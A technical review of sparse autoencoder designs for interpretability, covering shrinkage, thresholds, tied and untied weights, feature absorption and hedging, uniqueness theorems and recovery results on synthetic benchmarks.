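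The standard design prevents this by keeping every decoder direction at length 1. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, point out that rescaling the directions after each step takes careful coordination with the Adam optimiser. The alternative, which they use themselves, is to multiply each latent by the length of its decoder direction inside the penalty:

    λ Σᵢ zᵢ |dᵢ|

Halving a latent and doubling its direction then leaves the penalty unchanged, so the lengths need no constraint.

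A penalty on the squared weights also discourages very long decoder directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds such a penalty to SAEs, but notes that its effect depends on the other constraints. If the decoder directions are fixed at length 1, the sum of their squared entries is constant, so the penalty affects only the encoder.

### The encoder bias as a threshold

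Suppose the encoder rows are also a₁ and a₂. The input a₁ then gives the code (1, 0.6). The second response is false, and competition would remove it in sparse coding. A single-pass encoder can remove it with a bias of −0.6, but the bias also reduces the correct response from 1 to 0.4.

The same bias produces the shrinkage of the L1 penalty, because a ReLU latent can't have a threshold without subtracting it from every activation that passes it. In the one-latent example, the best value is x − λ/2 or zero, which is what a ReLU latent outputs if its encoder row equals its decoder direction and its bias is −λ/2.

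Training on reconstruction loss alone doesn't stop the wrong latent from firing. If the rows stay fixed and only one feature is active at a time, the squared error is 0.36 with no bias, 0.07 with a bias of −0.3, and 0.36 with a bias of −0.6. The bias of −0.3 gives the lowest error, but its code is (0.7, 0.3), so the wrong latent still fires. An L1 penalty lowers the bias further, but λ must reach about 0.96 before the wrong latent stops firing.

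The decoder bias, by contrast, can learn the average of what the latents fail to reconstruct, as c does in a linear autoencoder. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with one latent on two independent features that were active 25% and 20% of the time. The latent learned the more common feature, and the decoder bias learned the average of the other, which is 0.2 times its direction.

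### When autoencoders become sparse without an L1 penalty

Denoising and contractive autoencoders often learn sparse codes even though their objectives have no explicit sparsity term. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) traces this to the encoder bias, assuming data with mean zero and equal variance in every direction. Under that assumption, the average input to each latent's activation function is always zero without a bias, which limits how rarely the latent can fire when its weights have a bounded length.

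Let R be the regularising penalty, λ its strength, σ the standard deviation of the reconstruction error in each of the m input dimensions, and |w| the length of the latent's encoder row. Arpit and colleagues proved that a gradient step lowers the latent's average input if

    λ ∂R/∂b > 2σ√m |w|.

The right-hand side is the strongest upward push the reconstruction loss can give the bias. If the activation function goes to zero for very negative inputs, as ReLU and the logistic sigmoid do, a falling average input eventually makes the latent fire less often. Tanh goes to −1 instead, so the result doesn't cover it.

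They tested this with 1,000 latents on handwritten digits and small patches of photographs, keeping each latent's weights at length 1. With ReLU latents, strengthening the contractive penalty did not change the fraction of active latents. The theory predicts this, because the slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1 and a small change in the bias rarely alters it. With sigmoid latents, the code became sparser as the penalty grew. When the weights could change length, the trend became unpredictable. *Representation Learning* warns of a related problem, that the weights can compensate when the biases are penalised directly.

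ReLU networks trained with actual noise became sparser, contrary to the simplest version of the theory. Arpit and colleagues attribute this to a term that averages to zero over all possible noise but not within a small batch. Networks trained with that term alone also became sparser, which supports their explanation. These tests did not examine what the latents represented.

### The case against negative biases

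Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, agree that negative biases help during training but argue that they damage the code. A ReLU latent determines whether its direction contributes to the reconstruction and by how much. The bias helps select which directions contribute, but it distorts how much they contribute.

Making the weights longer doesn't remove the distortion. For example, a latent with tied weights and a bias of −0.6 needs a weight vector of length about 1.34 to reconstruct an input of strength 1 exactly. It then reconstructs a strength of 0.8 as 0.64 and a strength of 1.2 as 1.36. With no bias and a length of 1, it would reconstruct every positive strength correctly. Similarly, if the active latents have perpendicular unit weights and no biases, they reconstruct every point in the space they span, but fixed non-zero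 biases shift the result.

Konda and colleagues therefore trained latents that output w·x unchanged when it exceeded a threshold, usually 1, and zero otherwise, then removed the threshold after training. Their method reached an average precision of 50.4% in recognising actions in films, compared with 45.2% for a contractive autoencoder. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the best results of the two methods were almost equal, at 64.1% and 63.9% accuracy. Both tests measure classification, which uses the whole code. Removing the threshold suits that task, but it restores the weak false responses that make single latents hard to interpret.

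### Separating detection from size

Later SAEs keep the threshold and remove the shift. The gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes a gate and a magnitude for each latent. If the gate is positive, the latent is active and its value is the magnitude. Otherwise the latent is zero. With encoder rows a₁ and a₂ and a gate bias of −0.7, the gates for the input a₁ are 0.3 and −0.1. Only the first latent is active, and computing its magnitude without a bias gives the correct value of 1.

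The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gates. It still shrinks them, but only their signs affect the final code. An on–off switch has no useful gradient, so the loss also includes a term that measures how well the positive gates reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder. This extra reconstruction raises the computation per training step by 50%. Performance fell when Rajamanoharan and colleagues let the extra term change the decoder, which supports their idea of limiting the effects of L1 to detecting which features are active.

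The gate and magnitude paths share their directions and differ only in scale and bias, so a gated latent is equivalent to a JumpReLU. This activation function outputs zero below a threshold and its input unchanged above it. Konda and colleagues had used the same function with the same fixed threshold for every latent. JumpReLU SAEs learn their thresholds and keep them after training.

JumpReLU SAEs penalise L0 directly, so the penalty for an active latent is the same whatever its size and does not push it to shrink. But L0 changes only in steps and is flat between them, so it provides no useful gradient. Arpit and colleagues encountered the same problem in their experiments. With weights of length 1, their contractive penalty on ReLU latents simply counts the active ones, so it gave the biases no gradient. JumpReLU training uses an approximate gradient called a straight-through estimator.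 *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that JumpReLU users can't set the number of active latents in advance, so reaching a target takes extensive tuning.

TopK SAEs set the number of active latents directly by keeping the k largest on each input and setting the rest to zero. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) introduced the method, using tied weights and no other nonlinearity. It needs no sparsity penalty, so nothing pushes the surviving latents towards zero. The lengths of the decoder directions still matter, because halving a latent's encoder row and doubling its decoder direction preserves its contribution when it is active but can drop it out of the k largest.

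A fixed k also doesn't suit inputs that contain different numbers of features, as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) points out. With encoder rows a₁ and a₂, k = 1 gives the correct code for a₁ but drops one feature from a₁ + a₂. With k = 2, the code for a₁ is (1, 0.6), where 0.6 is the false response.

During training, BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs. For example, suppose the limit is four for a batch containing a₁, a₂ and a₁ + a₂. The candidate values are 1 and 0.6 for a₁, 0.6 and 1 for a₂, and 1.6 and 1.6 for a₁ + a₂. Keeping the four largest values activates exactly the right latents for each input, although both values for a₁ + a₂ are too high.

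### Measuring shrinkage

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tested for shrinkage by keeping the decoder fixed and searching for better latent values. The values rose on average for ReLU SAEs but not for TopK SAEs. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a small synthetic model, allowing only the latents that were already active to change. With about four active latents per input, the L1 SAE's values rose by 22.5% and its reconstruction error fell by 91%. The TopK SAE's values fell by only 0.05% on average, but its error still fell by 65%, so its encoder also made mistakes, though not consistently in one direction.

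Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured the bias of whole reconstructions with the ratio

    average of |reconstruction|² / average of (reconstruction · input).

In the one-latent example, the ratio is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. Comparing the lengths of reconstructions and inputs would be misleading, because even an unbiased reconstruction is shorter on average than its input if it leaves anything out. On a small language model, the ratio was about 1 for gated SAEs and below 1 for the standard design, where it fell further as λ increased.

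Correcting the activations undoes only part of the damage done by the L1 penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a standard SAE and learned a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the gated SAE, so the gated SAE's remaining advantage probably comes from better encoder and decoder directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* likewise found that better latent values closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs.

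### Tied and untied encoders

All the encoders so far used a₁ and a₂ as their rows, which is what tied weights require. With untied weights, the rows can instead be

    (1, −0.75)   and   (0, 1.25).

Each encoder row has a dot product of 1 with its own latent's decoder direction and 0 with the other latent's. The encoder is then the inverse of the decoder, so it separates the two features exactly without a threshold.

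The table compares the encoders on an input with one active feature and an input with two. Errors are squared distances.

| Encoder | Code for a₁ | Error | Code for a₁ + a₂ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, ReLU, no bias | (1, 0.6) | 0.36 | (1.6, 1.6) | 1.15 |
| Tied, ReLU, bias −0.6 | (0.4, 0) | 0.36 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Tied, JumpReLU, threshold 0.8 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1.6, 1.6) | 1.15 |
| Untied, ReLU, no bias | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |

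JumpReLU corrects the code when one feature is active, but when both are active, each latent still includes 0.6 from the other feature. The ReLU with a bias happens to be correct in that case because it subtracts exactly 0.6. Only the untied encoder is correct in both cases.

Untied rows amplify noise, though. The rows above have length 1.25, so if the noise is equal in every input direction, its variance in each latent is 1.56 times what it would be with rows of length 1. If the features had a dot product of 0.95, the variance would be about 10 times as large as with rows of length 1.

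Exact separation requires ED to be the identity matrix, so that each latent responds only to its own feature. This is impossible in an overcomplete SAE. In two dimensions with three features, for example, the first encoder row would have to be perpendicular to the other two decoder directions. If those directions aren't parallel, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and it doesn't respond to the first feature either. With k latents and m input dimensions, ED is a k × k matrix of rank at most m, while the identity has rank k. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the squared differences between their entries must sum to at least k − m. With 16,384 latents and 2,304 input dimensions, this minimum averages about 0.86 per latent.

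Exact copying is still possible because it requires DE, not ED, to be the identity. But copying the input doesn't separate its features. An overcomplete SAE therefore has to rely on thresholds and on few features being active at once to separate them, even if its weights are untied.

When their weights are untied, trained SAEs do learn encoder rows that differ from their decoder directions. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.57 between a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction. The similarity was lower for latents whose decoder directions were close to another latent's. This fits the example, where the untied rows have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the decoder directions but would match them if the features were perpendicular. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found an average of about 0.8 in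 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values in SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B.

Earlier authors valued weight tying as a constraint. *Switched linear encoding with rectified linear autoencoders* (2013) says that tying implicitly pushes the directions towards being perpendicular and unit length, and also halves the number of weights. In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014), tying improved generalisation in fully connected networks but hurt it in convolutional ones. The paper suggests that sparsity already constrained the convolutional networks so strongly that tying constrained them too much.

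For SAEs on language models, Brzozowski and Chung found a trade-off. In SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, tying left fewer latents unused but made reconstruction worse. Their own method requires only that each encoder row have a dot product of 1 with its decoder direction, so the row can be any vector of the form

    d/|d|² + (anything perpendicular to d).

For a₁, the untied row (1, −0.75) and the tied row (1, 0) both satisfy the constraint, because each has a dot product of 1 with a₁. In the paper's experiments, the constraint improved reconstruction, left almost no latents unused and gave more similar dictionaries across random seeds. It doesn't guarantee a sensible encoder direction, since (1, 50) also satisfies it. The evidence that the dot product tracks interpretability is also modest, since its correlation with automated interpretability scores was 0.32 in ordinary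 SAEs.

Untied weights can also cause absorption, in which a latent for a general feature stops firing when a more specific latent does. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent for US cities that doesn't fire on New York because a New York latent fires instead. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular unit directions, and f₂ is active only when f₁ is. An untied SAE can give its first latent the decoder direction f₁ but the encoder row f₁ − f₂, which switches it off whenever f₂ is present. The second latent then reconstructs f₁ + f₂ by itself, and the code has an L1 norm of 1.41, compared with 2 for the correct code. Both codes reconstruct the input perfectly, but the incorrect one has a lower sparsity penalty.

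A ReLU latent with tied weights can't switch off in this way, because its encoder row would have to equal f₁. But TopK with k = 1 can produce absorption even with tied weights. On the input f₁ + f₂, a latent pointing along f₁ + f₂ has a larger activation than the latent for f₁, so TopK keeps the first and sets the second to zero.

### Latents that never fire

If a ReLU latent is zero on every training input, the reconstruction loss gives it no gradient, and it may never recover. The same happens to a TopK latent that is never among the k largest. Brzozowski and Chung report that about 20% of latents were unused in standard ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 latents.

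Most remedies for unused latents give them new weights or a new gradient. Resampling replaces their weights during training, while an auxiliary loss trains them to reconstruct what the active latents missed. Changing the penalty can also help. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), gated SAEs trained with the length-weighted L1 penalty no longer needed resampling to avoid unused latents.

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) control how often each latent fires by adjusting its bias directly. Their SAE has tied directions and a separate output scale for each latent. Gradient descent trains everything except the encoder biases. Every 50 steps, the algorithm lowers the bias of any latent that has fired too often and raises the bias of any that has hardly fired. Groups of latents have different target frequencies (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on) so that the dictionary can include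 both common and rare features. The output scale can scale a response of 0.4 back up to 1, but it would also turn the correct responses to a₁ + a₂ into 2.5.

### Constraints on signs and overlap

SAE latents usually can't be negative. This constraint prevents most mixing of the latents, but it means that two features stored in exactly opposite directions need separate latents. Olshausen and Field's sparse codes could be negative, so one latent could represent both a feature and its opposite.

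Bal found that training doesn't always provide both. He trained SAEs on the code of a network that stored some features as opposite pairs, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. In the better of two TopK SAEs, the features in each of two pairs shared a decoder direction. In one pair, the shared latent fired whenever one feature was present but never fired in 500 tests of the other. The SAE had 128 latents for 22 well-represented features, so it had room for both. A score that ignores signs would still count both features as found, with a cosine similarity of almost 1.

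Another constraint, used in OrtSAE (2025), penalises pairs of latents whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity, to stop several latents from sharing parts of the same feature. The directions can't all be perpendicular when the dictionary is overcomplete. With 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarities must have a root mean square of at least 0.019. This minimum is small enough that the penalty can still remove large overlaps, but the penalty is appropriate only if the true features don't overlap much themselves. In the two-feature example, it would push the decoder away from the correct directions.

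### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs sum the reconstruction losses of several nested dictionaries, each made up of the first latents up to some cut-off. Nested dropout used the same idea to order the latents of a linear autoencoder. Matryoshka SAEs use it to make the early latents represent general features without relying on the later, more specific ones, which discourages absorption.

But the smallest dictionaries may be too narrow for the features in the data. Chanin and colleagues show that a narrow SAE can lower its reconstruction loss by mixing correlated features into one latent, a problem they call hedging. In one example, a general feature f₁ occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with a more specific feature f₂ on 10%, and the SAE has a single tied latent without biases. Every input has a positive dot product with the best direction, so the ReLU has no effect and the problem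 reduces to PCA without subtracting the mean. The best direction is proportional to f₁ + 0.30f₂, so the latent mixes the two features.

The losses of the first latent on its own show how nesting trades one problem for the other:

| First latent | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|
| Absorbed: represents f₁ but switches off when f₂ is present | 0.20 |
| Correct: represents f₁ whenever it is present | 0.10 |
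| Hedged: represents f₁ + 0.30f₂ | 0.07 |

Nesting penalises the absorbed latent most, but it also penalises the hedged latent less than the correct one. Chanin and colleagues calculated that the hedged latent keeps this advantage when an L1 penalty is added. They found that reweighting the nested losses gives a better balance between absorption and hedging, although both remain.

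## Recovering known features from synthetic data

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so it is hard to tell a correct dictionary from a wrong one that reconstructs the model's activations equally well. With synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the feature directions, generates inputs as sparse sums of them, trains an SAE on the inputs alone, and can then check its decoder directions against the true ones. Below, n is the number of true features, s is the number active on one input, and m is still the number of input dimensions.

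### When a sparse dictionary is unique

If only one feature is active on each input, every input lies on the line through the origin in that feature's direction. One input per feature is then enough to find all the directions, provided that no two features share a line.

When an input has two active features, it lies on the plane spanned by those features. Four linearly independent features in four dimensions give six such planes. The plane of f₁ and f₂ meets the plane of f₁ and f₃ only along f₁, so once the planes are known, the features can be found from their intersections.

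Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version. They assume the spark condition, under which two different codes with at most s active features never produce the same input. This holds if every set of 2s feature directions is linearly independent, which requires m to be at least 2s. Under this condition, and given enough suitably varied inputs, any dictionary that reconstructs every input exactly with at most s active latents has the true directions, up to order and scale.

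The proof uses a counting argument. Let N be the number of ways to choose s features out of n, and suppose the data contain sN inputs for each choice. A competing dictionary of the same size also has only N sets of s latents, so at least s of the inputs for each choice must use the same set. Those s inputs span the same subspace as the chosen features, so the latents in that set must span it too. Once all the subspaces match, so do their intersections, which give the features.

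This construction uses sN² inputs, or 72 for the four features above. With random feature strengths, (s + 1)N inputs are enough, or 18. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein had already shown in 2006 that the smaller number is enough, but they also had to assume that the competing dictionary and its codes satisfy similar conditions. For 3,200 features with 20 active, the smaller number is about 10⁵³. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and random data can need far fewer inputs. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) proved that a number of inputs proportional to m log m determines the codes when there are as many features as dimensions and the codes are random and sparse. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers both the dictionary and the codes with high probability if the codes are sparse enough.

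A unique dictionary may not look meaningful. Hillar and Sommer applied sparse coding to photograph patches that had been randomly compressed to half their original number of dimensions. The resulting decoder directions look like noise. But correlating the codes with the original patches recovers the usual edge patterns, because the codes are essentially those sparse coding finds on the full patches.

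*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) extends the uniqueness result to dictionaries of other sizes. Under similar conditions, no dictionary can reconstruct every input exactly with fewer than s active latents, and a dictionary with fewer than n directions must use at least 2s active latents on some inputs to reconstruct them all exactly.

SAE training may not meet the conditions of these theorems. The theorems require data that contain every combination of s features, codes with at most s active features, and exact reconstruction. They also allow any method of computing the codes, whereas an SAE must use its single-pass encoder.

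### Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that the true feature directions minimise the reconstruction loss of an SAE with at least n latents, tied weights, no biases and no sparsity penalty. They assume that the features are independent and form the opposite pairs and polygons of Elhage and colleagues' toy models. An SAE with the right directions can still give the wrong code.

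In one of their examples, the first feature has its own dimension, while the second and third point in opposite directions along another. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the input is (0.5, 0.2) and the SAE's code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature is the strongest, but the code shows it as weaker than the first and gives the third a strength of zero. The reconstruction is exact, but the squared error in the code is 1.28. No method could avoid this error, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same input.

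In another example, three features point to the corners of a triangle. If their strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the single-pass encoder gives the code (0.3, 0, 0). Some of the information loss is again unavoidable, because the three directions add up to zero and subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the input unchanged. But a search for the sparsest exact code would return (0.4, 0.2, 0), which includes the second feature that the encoder loses.

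Cui and colleagues prove that full recovery is possible when features are extremely sparse, meaning that two are almost never active together. Their theorem requires the dot products between features to be zero or negative, which allows at most two features per dimension. It is unsurprising that such arrangements need extreme sparsity. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so features arranged as a polygon can't satisfy the spark condition for two active features. Random directions in 100 dimensions satisfy it for up to 50 active features.

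They also claim that the solution is unique when the SAE has exactly n latents, but a plain ReLU doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the four features are u, −u, v and −v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. An SAE with latents along these directions reconstructs every input, but so does one with all four latents rotated by 45 degrees, where each feature activates two latents. An L1 penalty or a TopK activation with k = 1 would rule out the rotated solution.

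To handle less sparse features, Cui and colleagues multiply the reconstruction error in each input dimension by a weight, which is smaller for dimensions that mix more features. They report more interpretable latents in their experiments. Reweighting can't help in the opposite-pair example, because the reconstruction error there is zero whatever the weights.

Chen and colleagues proved a recovery result for an algorithm rather than a loss. The algorithm, described earlier, adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it fires. In their model, each input is a sum of at most s features with non-negative strengths, and there may be many more features than dimensions. Under their conditions on the data and the network, the algorithm recovers every feature. The guarantee covers the basic algorithm but not the version they use on language models, an empirical extension that gives groups of latents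 different target frequencies.

Controlling the firing rate helps because a latent that fires rarely is trained on a biased sample of inputs. If its direction leans slightly towards one feature, the inputs that pass its high threshold contain that feature unusually often, so the next update turns the latent further towards it. With a low threshold, the latent would also fire on many inputs without the feature, which would dilute this effect.

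### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs used in practice on synthetic data with 3,200 features, each a random unit vector in 100 dimensions. In the first version of the data, each feature is active on 0.625% of inputs, independently of the others, so about 20 are active at a time. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data in both width and sparsity. In the second version, some features are active on about 6% of inputs and others on as few as 3 in a million, again with about 20 active per input. The table shows the share of features that each SAE recovered.

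| SAE | Equal frequencies | Unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three SAEs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues point out that dictionary learning is computationally hard in general, and that its solution isn't unique under weak conditions. Non-uniqueness can't explain these failures, because any 40 random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent, so the spark condition holds for 20 active features. TopK's success also confirms that the data contain enough information to recover the features. The uniqueness theorems don't rule out the other three solutions, because they leave a third of the variance unexplained.

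Explaining two thirds of the variance is easy in this setting. For any input, the best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.35, so it accounts for about 12% of the squared length. If we subtract that part and repeat the search on the remainder, 20 steps account for roughly 90%. A dictionary with none of the true features could therefore reconstruct the data well, given a good enough method of choosing latents.

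Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is plausible, but they report no experiment that isolates this effect. BatchTopK differs from TopK only in applying the limit across a batch, so a small change in the constraint seems to make the difference between nearly complete success and complete failure. They also found that TopK's advantage disappears on real activations, where it beats partly random SAEs by no more than the other designs do. They regard the advantage as an artefact of the simple synthetic data.

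Even an encoder with the correct directions would give incorrect codes here. Suppose each active feature has strength 1 and the encoder rows are the true directions. The average response is then 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one, but overlap with the other active features adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45 to both. On a typical input, about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features therefore give a response above 1, and only about seven of the 20 largest responses belong to active features. The features point almost evenly in all directions, so no other linear encoder could separate them much better. TopK probably recovered nearly every direction but activated mostly the wrong latents on each input.

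When features appeared with unequal frequencies, all four SAEs recovered mainly the most common ones. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction loss, which weights each feature by how often it appears. The distribution they used supports this explanation, since the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all activations and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. If TopK recovered the most common features first, the features it missed make up more than half the dictionary but account for little more than 1% of activations.

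### Why a wrong dictionary can have a lower loss

The features in this data are independent of each other. When features depend on each other, the training objective itself can favour a wrong dictionary. Suppose f₁ represents dogs and f₂ represents golden retrievers, with perpendicular unit directions. f₁ appears alone on 20% of inputs and with f₂ on 10%. A dictionary with the directions f₁ and f₂ can reconstruct every input, and so can one with f₁ and f₁ + f₂.

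| Dictionary | Average active latents | Average L1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂ | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| f₁ and f₁ + f₂, scaled to length 1 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0 |

The second dictionary is sparser by either measure because it uses one latent instead of two whenever a golden retriever appears. This is the absorption described earlier for untied encoders. It is consistent with the uniqueness theorems because they require inputs for every combination of features, including a golden retriever without a dog, which never occurs.

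If f₂ sometimes appears alone, the merged direction reconstructs it badly. With an L1 penalty of 0.2, the merged dictionary still has the lower loss when f₁ accompanies f₂ more than about 80% of the time. With a penalty of 0.05, this threshold rises to about 94%. A weaker penalty therefore reduces absorption but can't prevent it in a strict hierarchy.

Hedging, in contrast, comes from the reconstruction loss and needs no sparsity penalty. Suppose an SAE has a latent that fires exactly when f₁ is present but has no latent for f₂. The decoder bias settles at the average input when the latent is off, and the decoder direction is the difference between the averages when it is on and off:

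    f₁ + [P(f₂ given f₁) − P(f₂ without f₁)] f₂.

If f₂ appears on half the inputs with f₁ and a tenth of those without it, the decoder direction becomes f₁ + 0.4f₂. When f₁ is present on 20% of inputs, including the f₂ component lowers the loss from 0.148 to 0.122. If the features are independent, the coefficient on f₂ is zero and the direction stays correct. This agrees with the one-latent experiment in *Feature Hedging* described earlier.

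Giving f₂ its own latent removes the cause of hedging. This requires a wider dictionary, but nobody knows how wide it would have to be for a language model. Reweighting the nested losses in Matryoshka SAEs reduces hedging but does not eliminate it.

Setting L0 wrongly can also give wrong directions, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, points out. For example, suppose a third of the inputs are f₁, a third are f₂ and a third are f₁ + f₂. A TopK SAE with k = 1 can use only one latent on each input. With the true directions, it misses one feature on every f₁ + f₂ input, for a loss of 0.33. The best dictionary keeps f₁ and turns the other direction about 32 degrees towards it, which lowers the loss to 0.13. (Keeping f₂ and turning f₁ works equally well.) Even if the features are independent and each appears on only 10% of inputs, one direction in the best dictionary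 turns by about 6 degrees.

If L0 is too high, the data no longer determine the directions. With k = 2, the directions (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) reconstruct f₁, f₂ and their sum exactly with non-negative codes, but f₁ activates both latents. This dictionary has the same reconstruction loss as the true one.

In both cases, the decoder directions are no longer orthogonal. According to Peng and colleagues, Chanin and his coauthors found that a wrong k makes the learned directions correlated, and suggested choosing the k at which they are closest to orthogonal. This method assumes the true directions are nearly orthogonal.

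### A benchmark with correlated features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger synthetic test that includes these dependencies. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active on an average input. Some features are active much more often than others. The test arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, at most one child of each parent can be active at a time, and a child's activation is stronger when its parent's is. Random correlations also link the features.

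To generate an input, the benchmark draws correlated Gaussian numbers, one for each feature, and activates the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. It then switches off any feature whose parent is inactive and leaves only one active child per parent. The recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect that SAEs on language models will always be too narrow.

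The experiments use two main measures of success. The first pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The second treats each latent as a detector of the true feature closest to it in direction and computes the latent's F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present).

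Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures despite their poor reconstruction, with an F1 score of up to about 0.88. Raising L0 improved recall but reduced precision, and no setting gave a near-perfect detector. Logistic regression classifiers trained with the true labels averaged an F1 score of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear classifier can extract most of the information from the inputs. The comparison favors the classifiers, because an SAE trains without labels and has too few latents for three quarters of the features.

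Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the inputs best but scored poorly on both measures of feature quality. They choose latents one at a time, each time taking the latent that best matches what remains of the input and subtracting its contribution. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, even as their latents matched the features less well.

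The step-by-step search described for the 100-dimensional data gives a likely reason. By the same estimate, 25 steps of search over 4,096 random directions would explain about a third of the variance in 768 dimensions and about 70% in 256. A good search therefore depends less on having the right dictionary when the space is more crowded. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest this may be why simple linear encoders are hard to beat, since a more powerful encoder can exploit accidental overlaps between directions.

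They also varied the dependencies between features. Stronger correlations raised explained variance and slightly lowered F1, as expected from hedging. When feature strengths varied more, every SAE's directions improved but its detection got worse, because weak activations were hard to distinguish from interference. Ordinary L1 SAEs had the best directions in that setting.

Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. They measured recovery by finding each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction, then averaging these values over all the true features.

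| SAE | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

TopK therefore still leads when features are correlated, at least on this measure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include plain TopK, so their results don't contradict this. But the two studies' results do conflict for Matryoshka SAEs, which came first in one and last in the other. The different measures probably explain part of this conflict. An average over all the true features includes thousands of rare ones, whereas an average over 4,096 matched pairs favors an SAE that represents a smaller number of features well.

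Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAE designs and training are the bottleneck, since the benchmark's features are linear directions by construction. That conclusion is fair for the benchmark, but how far it applies to language models depends on the number of features, their frequencies and their correlations. The two acknowledge that nobody knows the right values for these.

### Do larger dictionaries recover more?

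Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about SAEs that have fewer latents than there are features. Under their recovery principle, a dictionary recovers more features as it grows, starting with the most common. For a dictionary with m latents, let T be the average number of active features that are not among the m most common. The theorem guarantees recovery of every feature whose frequency is at least CT, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. It assumes that the sparsity is right, that the training loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that no feature always accompanies another.

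The theorem assumes a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, which is hard to achieve. It also assumes that the same number of features is active on every input. With as many latents as features, the best possible loss is then zero, so the trained loss must be zero too. In Korznikov and colleagues' data with equal frequencies, the number of active features varies around 20, so the true directions can't reconstruct every input exactly with only 20 latents per input. But with the best choice of latents, those directions would leave less than a tenth of the variance unexplained, whereas three of the trained SAEs left a third. Peng and colleagues compare a dictionary with the best one achievable using any method of computing codes, and single-pass encoders can fall far short of that.

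On SynthSAEBench, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. An SAE with 4,096 latents leaves out 12,288 features, each with a frequency of at least 0.0005, so T is at least 6. The most common feature has a frequency of 0.4, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the SAE will recover even one feature unless C is below about 0.07. In practice, trained SAEs recover many, and Peng and colleagues also found much better recovery in their own simulations than the theorem guarantees.

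A second theorem covers hierarchies, but it guarantees only that some latent fires when each feature is present, not that its direction is correct. The reason is that if f₂ appears only with f₁, and their strengths are z₁ and z₂, then for any number t

    z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ = (z₁ + tz₂)f₁ + z₂(f₂ − tf₁).

For positive t, both sides have the same latents active on every input, so sparsity can't determine t. Setting t = −1 gives the merged direction f₁ + f₂, and the latent for f₁ switches off when the two strengths are equal. Peng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one, which would make z₁ − z₂ negative. Where that assumption fails, the theorem doesn't rule out absorption.

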